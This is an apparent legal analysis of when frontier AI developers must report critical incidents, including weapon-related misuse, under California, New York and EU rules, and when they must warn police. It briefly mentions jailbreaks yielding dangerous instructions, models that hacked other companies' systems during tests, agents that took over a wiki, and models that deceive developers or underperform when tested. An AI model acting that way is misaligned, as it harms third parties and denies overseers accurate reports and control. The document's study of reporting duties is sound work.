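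The Assembly committee's September analysis contains support for both readings. It records that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". But the wording about materialisation was the same in July, so the change was to other categories, such as weight theft. The analysis also gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of a critical incident that a developer must report to the police. That goes further than the broad reading, because someone can develop a weapon without hurting anyone. California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but this example is difficult to reconcile with a text that requires harm.

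Commentators have mostly discussed whether harm must already have occurred, not how much harm is required. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) appears to take the strict view, describing the requirement as "materialized catastrophic harm" and the bar for reporting as high. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that an employee who reports a company's failure to warn of imminent danger will probably be protected only if some harm has already occurred, except in deception cases. Transformer, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, likewise complains that developers need not act on a risk "until after harm has already occurred". The Institute's and Transformer's statements are both compatible with the broad reading.

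The strict reading seems more likely to win in court because it fits the grammar of the definition better, but it isn't certain enough for a developer to rely on after a failed mass attack. Failing to file a required report could lead to a penalty and would be hard to defend in public, while filing an unnecessary one takes some staff time. New York may get an answer sooner than California, because the RAISE Act gives its regulator direct power to make rules, as Gluck notes.

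On either reading, a plot that the police stop before anyone is hurt falls outside this part of the definition. This excludes the Brazilian farmer's arrest and the five biological cases that Anthropic described in September 2026. But if a plotter accidentally poisoned himself while preparing an attack on a railway station, the broad reading would require a report.

### Three attacks that involved no AI

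Three well-documented attacks illustrate how high the threshold is. For each attack, the table assumes that a frontier model had given the attackers expert-level help, that the help contributed materially, and that the information was not publicly accessible.

| Attack | Deaths | Reportable on the strict reading? | Reportable on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella in Oregon, 1984 | 0 | Probably not | Arguably |
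| Sarin in Tokyo, 1995 | 13 or 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | Only if property damage exceeded $1 billion | Probably |

In 1984, followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, to test a plan for keeping voters at home during a county election. Török and colleagues (1997, *Journal of the American Medical Association*) counted 751 people with salmonella, 45 of whom were hospitalized. It was the largest bioterrorist attack in American history by number of victims. If a hospital stay is the test of serious injury, the attack would fall six people short of the threshold.

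The attackers also visited several restaurants over a period of weeks, so a developer could argue that there was more than one incident. On the broad reading, more than 50 serious injuries would then have to be foreseeable from a single incident. Because so many people fell ill in total, that is at least arguable if the whole campaign counts as one incident, but less so if each restaurant is counted separately.

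Oregon is also the case where a report would have helped most. Health officials didn't initially conclude that the contamination was deliberate, and investigators took about a year to establish that it was. A developer with the group's conversations on file might have been able to tell them within days, but under the strict reading it would have had no duty to do so.

The Tokyo attack is much easier to classify. On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five underground trains. The usual official death toll is 13, and a fourteenth victim, who had lived with severe injuries since the attack, died in 2020. *Ataxia* (Smithson and Levy, 2000), a study for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, gives an early count of 12 dead, 17 critically ill and 37 severely ill. That total of 66 exceeds the threshold even without the many hundreds whom doctors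 classed as moderately ill. The releases were simultaneous parts of one plan, so they look like a single incident.

The margin is still small for an attack that sent more than 5,000 people to hospitals. Most of them had mild symptoms or none. Okumura and colleagues (1996) studied the 640 patients whom one Tokyo hospital received on the day of the attack, and classed 528 as mild, 107 as moderate and five as critical. An incident team reading early news reports of thousands of casualties would have strong grounds to think that more than 50 of the injuries were serious, but could not safely assume it.

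A developer would more plausibly dispute that its model contributed materially. Aum employed trained chemists and had built its own production plant, so it might have managed without a chatbot. The model would still have contributed materially if it had solved a problem that was holding up the chemists.

The anthrax letters of 2001 show how the two thresholds can give different results. An attacker posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators, in two batches about three weeks apart. Jernigan and colleagues (*Emerging Infectious Diseases*, 2002) counted 22 cases, including five deaths. Even if every case was serious, the total would be less than half the number of victims required.

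The property damage was far larger in proportion. Schmitt and Zacchia (2012) estimated that decontamination cost about $320 million. An FBI estimate, which the *Washington Post* reported in 2005, put the total damage at more than $1 billion. The estimates presumably differ because they include different losses. A developer would have to decide which losses were property damage rather than, for example, extra spending on security or medicine, and whether two batches of letters made one incident or two.

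These accounting questions matter less on the broad reading. Health authorities recommended a long course of antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have been exposed, which is good evidence that more than 50 serious illnesses were foreseeable. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the attacker was already an expert, and a developer might again argue that its model had added little. The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" would not help the developer, because a government scientist who mails anthrax is not acting lawfully.

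### New York's repealed definition

New York would have treated some of these cases differently under the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. Developers would have had to report a "safety incident", which meant either a known case of "critical harm" or one of several warning signs, if it provided "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The warning signs included the theft of model weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls and the unauthorised use of a model.

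The earlier definition of critical harm required the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. That is about twice the current number of victims, but a developer could have had to report a warning sign before anyone was hurt. If a user broke into someone else's account, got substantial help with a biological weapon and was arrested the next day, the developer might have had to report it under the earlier definition but would not have to under the current one.

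The March 2026 rewrite repealed these definitions before they took effect, but some published guides still reflect them. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes a ban on deploying models that create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a term the new definitions don't contain. Singer and Phillips-Robins were also writing about the earlier bill when they said California's reporting standard was significantly higher than New York's.

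Gluck's chart from January 2026 is more confusing because it mixes the two versions. It correctly describes the states' definitions of a critical safety incident as identical, but adds that New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. The replacement bill's definitions don't include that test, and their closest wording applies only to deception by a model. References to "critical harm" or a threshold of 100 people usually indicate that a summary is outdated.

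## Testing an event against the European definition

One poisoning death in Lyon is enough for a report to the AI Office if the chatbot led to it, even indirectly. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident with one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
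- (c) a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The definition sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. It also doesn't mention weapons, expert-level assistance or publicly accessible information, so a developer can't use most of the arguments it could make in California. A European dispute is more likely to be about whether the harm was serious and whether the model led to it.

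The Act defines neither "serious" nor "indirectly". The most detailed official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a consultation on that draft. Article 73 places a separate duty on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, and the draft expressly excludes reports about general-purpose models. But both reporting duties use the term defined in Article 3(49), so the draft is still a reasonable guide to what the words mean.

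The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one.

The Commission has issued two other documents for general-purpose models. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies "serious incident" to these models, according to the draft guidance. The second, a reporting template, followed on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* confirms that they will guide enforcement. An incident team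 should therefore check the guidelines before relying on the Article 73 draft.

### The four kinds of harm

Under the draft, serious harm to health can include a life-threatening illness, any condition that requires a hospital stay, and a temporary impairment of a bodily function. Any one of the 45 hospitalizations after the Oregon salmonella attack would probably qualify, but all 45 together would fall short of the American threshold. The minor burn in *Bond* would probably not be serious enough.

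The draft also counts psychological illness that stops someone from functioning day to day, which could make even a failed attack reportable. Suppose a chemical device in a concert hall fails and poisons nobody, but a woman in the audience is too traumatised to return to work for months. If a model had helped to build the device, its developer might have to report her illness. The draft lists birth defects as well, so with some chemicals the reportable harm might appear months after the exposure.

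The draft's main test for property damage is whether it leaves something unfit for its intended use. The cost of the damage isn't decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. If someone contaminated a €20,000 car and a specialist cleaned it for €900, the damage would be too small. If nobody could safely drive the car again, the damage would probably be serious. One farmer's poisoned cattle could also qualify, although the loss would be far below the $1 billion that the state laws require.

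Whether environmental harm is serious depends on its extent, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and the condition of the area beforehand. If a chemical wiped out most of the life in a river for several years, the harm would almost certainly be serious.

An attack on a reservoir could also count as disruption of critical infrastructure. The disruption has to be irreversible, but the draft treats contamination of water, soil or air as a sign of irreversibility, so the attack might qualify even if engineers could eventually clean the reservoir. Closing a railway station for an afternoon probably wouldn't qualify. The Code of Practice sets its shortest deadline for infrastructure disruption, so the classification affects how soon the incident must be reported.

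The fundamental-rights category is unlikely to matter much in a chemical or biological case. The Commission limits it to significant, large-scale interference with rights, and its examples include recruitment software that rejects people because of their ethnicity. A poisoning would normally be reportable because of the injury.

### When a model indirectly leads to harm

Under the draft's test, an incident causes harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. This can be true even if someone else's decision comes between the incident and the harm. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result, which harms the patient.

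Unlike that doctor, who made an honest mistake, a poisoner acts deliberately. The draft partly addresses this difference by covering "reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a system but not unexpected use. A developer could hardly call a chemical or biological attack unexpected, because the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address that risk, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* notes. The murder of one relative is further from the large-scale dangers those rules target, but after the allegations in Charlotte and Brazil, a developer would find it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

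A more promising argument for the developer is that the poisoner would have succeeded without the chatbot, perhaps by using the same information from a library book. This argument is the nearest equivalent to an exclusion for public information, which the European definition lacks. The words "in its concrete form" make the argument harder to make, since a death from a different poison a month later would not be the same harm.

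The test also works badly if the poisoner got the same answer from two chatbots. Each developer could say that the other's model would have been enough, and neither would report. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. The paper is concerned with AI systems that interact, such as pricing algorithms that react to one another, but its objection applies here too.

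The draft's definition of "incident" may also exclude some misuse. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. That fits a case where a user's prompts get past a model's safeguards, but it doesn't obviously fit one where the model correctly answers an innocent-looking question about a toxic garden plant. The draft also cites a broader definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which an AI incident is any event where the development or use of an AI system results in actual harm. The broader definition seems more sensible for misuse, because the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model did what its developer intended.

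### A definition for systems and a duty for models

Article 3(49) refers to an incident of an AI *system*, but Article 55 places the reporting duty on the provider of a *model*. A system is the finished product that runs on the model, such as a chatbot. The mismatch hardly matters when one company supplies both. If the Lyon suspect used a start-up's app, however, the duty to report falls on the company that developed the underlying model, even though the system is the start-up's.

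Read literally, the definition might allow the developer to say that it had no system and therefore no incident. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of Article 55, and EU courts generally avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of its effect. The Commission acknowledged the mismatch in its draft guidance and referred developers to the Code of Practice.

Under the European Commission's Code, the test is instead whether the "involvement" of the signatory's model directly or indirectly led to the harm. The Code doesn't define involvement, but it requires companies to match the resources they put into handling an incident to the "degree of involvement of their model". A small contribution can therefore count if it helped lead to the harm, but the developer would have nothing to report if the suspect had used the chatbot only for an unrelated task, such as writing a birthday card.

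The Code also treats variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. A developer would therefore struggle to argue that it need not report an incident because the suspect used a version with weaker safeguards. It is less clear how far this applies to a copy that an outsider has heavily modified.

A signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. Suppose the hospital in Lyon identifies the poison, and the suspect's conversations from the week before the death discuss that poison and how to obtain it. The suspicion would then meet this standard, even if the suspect denied following the advice. It would be much weaker if the conversations concerned a different substance, or if the suspect had bought the poison before opening the account. The Code doesn't give a percentage for "reasonable likelihood", but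 it probably requires less than a finding that the model more likely than not led to the death.

### Companies that build products on the model

A company that builds a product on someone else's model may have to file a separate report under Article 73, but only if the product is a high-risk AI system. Whether it is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines Of Classification*. High-risk systems include some AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, and AI for specific uses in fields such as critical infrastructure, education and law enforcement. A user's plan to poison someone doesn't make a general-purpose chatbot app high-risk.

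Suppose a manufacturer builds a general-purpose model into the safety controls of a machine that mixes industrial chemicals, and the machine counts as high-risk. Someone manipulates the controls to release toxic gas, and a worker goes to hospital. Under Article 73, the manufacturer would report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, in the country where the gas escaped. The model's developer might also have to report to the AI Office under Article 55.

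Under the draft, an attack on a waterworks through its AI controls would require an Article 73 report only if it breached fundamental rights. The draft sets this limit for water and energy services because other EU laws already require their operators to notify the authorities of serious disruptions. It applies the same limit to AI in medical devices.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies probably owe no Article 73 reports for those systems before the relevant date. If the mixing machine released its gas in 2027, its manufacturer might have to report under product safety law but probably not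 under the AI Act.

The postponement doesn't change the model developer's duty under Article 55. So for now, the AI Office depends on a report from the developer, even though the manufacturer may know far more about what went wrong.

### Near misses

Suppose a user gets around a model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), obtains dangerous instructions and then does nothing with them. The Code calls this a near miss, because it could have become a serious incident but has not led to any of the four kinds of harm. A plot that the police stop after the plotter has obtained useful instructions is normally a near miss too. It is debatable whether a request that the model refuses also counts, because the safeguard worked.

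Signatories to the Code don't have to file a separate report for a near miss. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the AI Act doesn't use the term. But under the Code, signatories must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, and they must take near misses into account when they identify the risks that a model could pose.

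Near-miss data goes into an incident report only after a serious incident has occurred. Measure 9.2 of the Code requires the developer to include any patterns from its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". For example, if the developer searched its records after the Lyon death and found that 30 other users had got past the safeguards in the same way, it would have to include this in a later report, though not in its first.

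This is a weakness in the system, because the 30 earlier cases would have been most useful to the AI Office before anyone died. The office might learn of them sooner if they led the company to change its safety framework, since signatories must send the office each new version and explain the changes. An incident team should keep searchable records of near misses, including how the user got around the safeguards and what the model supplied.

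### Stolen weights and other cybersecurity breaches

Signatories to the Code must also report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt. The Code's definition of theft covers unauthorised access as well as copying, whether by a person or by the model itself.

Article 3(49) doesn't have a category for stolen model weights. A company that hasn't signed the Code would have to decide whether the theft seriously harmed property. It probably didn't, because the original weights still work and the draft guidance mainly covers damage that makes property unusable. A non-signatory might therefore have nothing to report until someone used the stolen copy to cause harm.

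Even a signatory could try this argument, because the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions wherever the two conflict. But the company would then be refusing to make a report it had specifically promised, and the Commission could reasonably question its commitment to the Code.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The breaches injured nobody, but both companies told the Commission about them before they became public, a Commission official told reporters, according to The Indian Express. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the AI Act required a report of that breach but may not require one for future incidents.

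OpenAI also filed a serious incident report after its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) took over a disused German wiki. Hennis doubts that this met the legal definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and there was no obvious serious damage to property. The Commission confirmed receiving the report but didn't say which article OpenAI had filed it under. Hennis suggests that the Code makes doubtful cases easier to report by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". If he is right, the filing is evidence of OpenAI's caution, and other developers shouldn't treat it as a precedent for what the law requires.

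### Harm outside the EU

Suppose the victim had died in São Paulo instead of Lyon, after the poisoner used a chatbot that is also available in France. Article 3(49) refers to "the death of a person" without specifying where the person must be. On a literal reading, the developer would have to report the death to the AI Office.

The purpose of the duty supports that reading. The same model is available in São Paulo and Lyon, so if a Brazilian user finds a way around its safeguards, a French user can probably do the same. The AI Office would have good reason to want to know about the Brazilian case before that happened. The Code's instruction to search police reports, news and social media for incidents also isn't limited to European sources.

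The opposing argument relies on the Act's wider aims. The Code's stated objective is to protect people from the harmful effects of AI "in the Union", and the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. The draft guidance also implies that an incident has a European location, because companies must report to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. But that instruction concerns Article 73. Reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office, which covers the whole EU, so the developer knows where to send one even if the incident has no European location.

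The literal reading seems stronger, at least when the same version of the model is available in Europe, but this is still uncertain. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic where their incidents had affected the EU, which suggests that location matters to it in some way. A careful developer would report the death in São Paulo and state clearly where it happened. There might not also be a national authority in the EU to notify.

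*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the Act may still cover models never released to the public. A company should therefore take legal advice before dismissing an incident on the grounds that the model was only for internal use.

### Eight events under both tests

The table shows the results of both tests for eight events. The results assume that the model meets the computing thresholds of all three laws, that its developer has signed the Code, and that any harm occurs in the EU. For rows with casualties, they also assume that the model gave expert-level help with a weapon, that this help contributed materially to a single attack, and that the information was not publicly accessible. "Uncertain" means that the result depends on an unsettled reading of the law or on facts not given in the row.

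Deception by a model is the only one of these events for which the state laws may require a report and the European rules probably don't. The Code defines deception to include a model that notices it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, but doesn't list deception among the events that signatories must report.

| Event | European test | California and New York test |
|---|---|---|
| The model blocks a dangerous request | No. Nobody comes to harm. | No. Nobody comes to harm. |
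| A jailbreak yields dangerous instructions, but nobody uses them | No. This is a near miss, which the developer should record. | No. Misuse through a chat account requires harm. |
| Police arrest a plotter before any release | No, unless the preparations hurt someone or did serious damage. Otherwise this is a near miss. | No, if the preparations harmed nobody. |
| One person dies of poisoning | Yes. One death is enough. | No, unless the poisoning put more than 50 people at risk, in which case the result is uncertain. |
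| An attack kills 12 people | Yes. Each death would be enough on its own. | Uncertain. The strict reading requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the broad reading requires only a foreseeable risk of harm on that scale. |
| An attack seriously injures 60 people | Yes. One serious injury is enough. | Yes. The number of injuries exceeds 50, so both readings give the same result. |
| A thief copies the weights, but nobody is injured | Yes, under the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches. Uncertain for a company that hasn't signed the Code. | No. Weight theft is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. |
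| A model deceives its developer about biological work | Uncertain, but probably no. Deception alone is not one of the listed harms. | Uncertain. Yes, if the model undermined the developer's controls outside a test designed to elicit deception and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. |

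## Warning police and health authorities

A regulator may not see an incident report until days after an attack, which is too late if the attacker still has some of the poison. California and New York therefore add a faster duty. Once a developer learns that a critical safety incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it has 24 hours to tell an authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's.

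The rule began as an amendment by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. The committee's summary mentioned only law enforcement, but the final text lists police and public safety agencies as examples of a wider group of authorities. A developer can therefore meet the 24-hour deadline by calling the FBI or a health department, and doesn't have to contact Cal OES or the DFS office within that time.

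### What triggers the duty

The 24-hour deadline applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. For misuse through a chat account, this means that someone has come to harm and, on the strict reading, that more than 50 people have. The remaining danger can be much smaller. Suppose 60 wedding guests fall seriously ill from poisoned food, and the poisoner's conversations show that he also plans to kill his brother. The threat to the brother is enough to start the 24 hours, but it would not be if the guests had not been poisoned.

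Neither law defines "imminent". On a natural reading, the incident still poses an imminent risk of death if some of the guests are critically ill, even if the poisoner is in custody. A warning from the developer might help even if the hospital already knows about the danger, because the doctors may not know which poison they are treating and might learn it from the conversations.

### Whether the ordinary report is still due

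Both states make the ordinary duty to report (within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York) "subject to" the 24-hour clause. Lawyers normally use that phrase to establish which provision takes priority if two conflict. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a developer that has warned the police must still report to the state office.

The better reading is that the developer must both give the warning and file the report with Cal OES. The two duties don't conflict, because a developer can call the FBI today and file with Cal OES next week. If the warning replaced the report, Cal OES might never hear about the most urgent incidents, and its yearly summary for the legislature would omit them. Against this reading, lawmakers could have written "in addition to", and "subject to" has little effect if both duties always apply. But the report is a short form, and a developer that didn't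 file it would risk a penalty.

One message might satisfy both duties if Cal OES is a suitable authority. This is plausible for a chemical release in California, since Cal OES runs the state's warning centre and takes reports of hazardous spills. The DFS office is part of a financial regulator and would be a poor choice in an emergency.

### Choosing the authority

The statutes require disclosure to "an authority", so notifying one is legally enough. A chemical or biological attack will often justify notifying both the police, who search for the attacker, and health officials, who care for the victims.

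| What the developer knows | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is under way or about to start | Local police, then the FBI | Police in the country concerned |
| Someone is preparing a chemical or biological weapon | The FBI field office's weapons of mass destruction coordinator | National police, or Europol if the country is unclear |
| A toxic chemical is escaping | Local emergency services and the National Response Center | Local emergency services, who can consult a poison centre |
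| People may have caught or swallowed a biological agent | State or local health department, and the FBI | National or regional health authority, and the police |

Each FBI field office has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator, who works with local police, fire services and health departments. The National Response Center, which the US Coast Guard staffs around the clock, takes reports of chemical releases and passes them to other federal agencies. Federal law generally makes whoever is in charge of the facility or vessel responsible for reporting a chemical release, so a report from a model's developer would usually be voluntary.

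Health departments matter most when symptoms take days to appear. They can tell hospitals what to look for, and they can find other people who ate the same food.

Neither state law requires the authority to be American. If the danger is in Lyon, the French police are the obvious choice, together with the regional health agency if other people may have been exposed. National health authorities use a closed EU system to alert one another and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. A developer can't file an alert there, so it should contact the national or regional authority.

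An incident team should collect direct telephone numbers in advance. If an employee in San Francisco dials 911 about a threat in Ohio, the call goes to San Francisco's dispatchers.

### Plots that nobody has carried out

The 24-hour duty probably doesn't apply before an attack, when a warning could do the most good. A user might get expert help from a model to make a nerve agent, buy the ingredients and name the railway station he intends to attack. If nobody has been hurt, there is normally no critical safety incident, so neither California's nor New York's law requires the developer to tell anyone.

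Developers have already faced less extreme versions of this choice. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into such requests. OpenAI said most of them concerned poisons. The company suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Employees reportedly thought high school biology students could have followed some of the answers.

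These accounts don't establish how many of the users meant harm. People also ask about poisons because they are writing a novel or worrying about a child who has eaten a berry. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains that US law doesn't generally require AI companies to report such requests, so OpenAI could decide whether to report them.

### What American law permits

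The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986, restricts when certain communication and computing services may hand over their users' messages. Courts have not settled whether it covers chatbots. If it doesn't, it places no limit on what their developers can tell the police.

If section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code applies, its emergency exception lets a provider disclose messages to a government body when it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, points out that the exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it. The exception applies even if only one person is in danger and nobody has been hurt, so it covers the railway plot that the state laws miss.

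Companies can also use it to answer urgent requests from the authorities. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* records ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to one. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

The Act defines a government body as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. A state health department qualifies, but a private hospital and the French police don't. This may be one reason OpenAI sent its warning about the Brazilian farmer through the FBI. An American developer with an urgent warning for Lyon may also have to send the user's messages through the FBI, which takes time. The Act is less strict about account details such as the user's name.

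### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

European law may require a warning where American law only permits one. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, a provider of "hosting services" must "promptly inform" the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. It must also give them all the relevant information it has.

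The duty in Article 18 covers crimes that are "likely to take place" as well as past ones. It sets no minimum number of victims and doesn't require the danger to be imminent. If a developer finds that a user in Lyon is planning to poison a relative, the developer would have to tell the French police even if the relative hasn't yet been harmed.

If the provider can't identify the country with reasonable certainty, it must inform the police where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, or both. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so it would inform the Irish police, Europol or both. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA, publishes guidance for companies that send it these notifications.

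All of this depends on whether a chatbot provider is a hosting service. The DSA defines hosting as storing user-provided information at the user's request. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU can stop AI chatbots from aiding violent attacks* argues that chatbots "neatly fit this definition" because they store users' prompts. That is convincing for a chatbot that keeps a history for the user to reopen, but less so for one that deletes each conversation immediately, since the user wanted an answer and didn't ask the company to store anything.

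The Commission has not resolved the question. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from January 2027, including assessing risks to public security (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But the designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. The status of the ordinary chat function remains open, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The DSA is also unclear about whether a search engine is a hosting service.

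OpenAI's practice is some evidence that hosting rules apply. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT among the services covered and describes how the company handles notices under Article 16, which binds hosting providers. But the letter also covers a discussion forum and a video generator, so it isn't a clear admission that the chat function is hosting. The letter doesn't mention Article 18.

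More official guidance may follow. The European Commission consulted on Article 18 between November 2025 and January 2026. The subjects included which offences count and how to identify the right country, according to the Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation*. Until the position is clearer, a developer with European users would be wise to assume that Article 18 applies to stored conversations.

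### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't prevent a developer from warning the police, but the developer needs a legal basis for sharing personal data. If Article 18 applies, the duty to comply with it provides that basis. Otherwise the developer can probably rely on protecting someone's life or on its legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime, which the GDPR's recitals recognise.

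The developer should share only what the recipient needs. A health agency looking for people who ate contaminated food may need to know the restaurant and the suspected agent, but not the suspect's name. The GDPR gives extra protection to conversations about someone's health, religion or politics, and to data transferred outside the EU. For a European user, contacting the French police directly is simpler under the GDPR than going through the FBI, although the Stored Communications Act may make the FBI route simpler. The developer's lawyers should decide how to handle such cases before one arises.

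### Developers' own rules for calling the police

Where no law requires a warning, the decision depends on company policy. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026), the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers send the most serious cases for further investigation, which uses structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI can refer a case to law enforcement even if the user hasn't stated the target, means and timing of an attack.

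OpenAI came under pressure over these rules after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which eight people died. The company had banned the attacker's account in June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees had discussed the attacker's messages and some had wanted to call the police. The company decided that the case did not meet its threshold.

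O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. She said that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible some months earlier and would now refer the attacker's first account to the police. By her description, the main change came before the shooting, although the public learned of it afterwards. New commitments in the letter included direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name.

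OpenAI now refers far more cases to the police. Before the change, it typically referred about 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is more than 25 times the earlier rate, though OpenAI may have counted referrals differently and its user numbers have also changed. According to Rijo, the company didn't say which countries were involved or how many cases led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

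Anthropic also refers users to the police. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, a woman in Florida whom the company reported in September 2026 faces a felony charge. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts this as one of two referrals within six weeks. The other was over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive. Brinsa says that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral.

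OpenAI's rule is narrower than Article 18 in that it requires the risk to be imminent. A user who is slowly learning to make a toxin, with a victim in mind but no date, may not meet that requirement, but under Article 18 a hosting provider that suspected the user was likely to commit the crime would still have to report it. If Article 18 covers chatbots, a developer that applied the "imminent and credible" test to its European users could break the law.

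### The privacy objection

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff met to work out when to call the police, using about ten cases. Investigators wanted many more referrals, Mint reports, while the company's lawyers argued for restraint and more privacy for users. The company was concerned that police arriving unannounced can cause a young person and their family serious distress. In one case, OpenAI didn't report a Texas teenager who had role-played a shooting at his school, and employees know of no violence by him since.

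Mistaken referrals can harm users. A referral led to 54 days in custody for the Brazilian farmer, who may be innocent. Referring many users could also discourage people from discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot that might have persuaded them to get help.

In biology, scientists are the people most likely to be wrongly reported, and Anthropic could not establish what the people in its five published cases intended. If one in 100 users with suspicious biological requests were planning an attack, a company that reported them all would report 99 innocent people for each would-be attacker.

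Supporters of wider referral can point to Tumbler Ridge, where a warning might have given police a chance to intervene. They can also cite a Florida case in which OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described plans to kidnap and kill his former girlfriend. The FBI alerted local investigators, and a court later sentenced him to eight years' probation, according to BZH Life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian article that cites the German newspaper Bild. The possible scale of a biological attack strengthens their case, because a small chance of hundreds of deaths can justify a call that a small chance of a minor assault would not.

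That argument is much stronger when the user has done something besides asking questions, such as buying materials, choosing a target or lying about where they work. When the weapon could kill many people, a developer could reasonably call the police with less evidence that an attack is imminent, while still requiring some sign of intent. It should send the model's answers as well as the user's messages. Leaving out the answers can remove context that would show the user was joking or writing fiction, even though it may look better for privacy.

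## When each deadline starts and ends

New York's DFS office has confirmed on its website that a 24-hour warning to the police doesn't replace the 72-hour report, according to Infobae. The law firm Wiley reads the RAISE Act the same way in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

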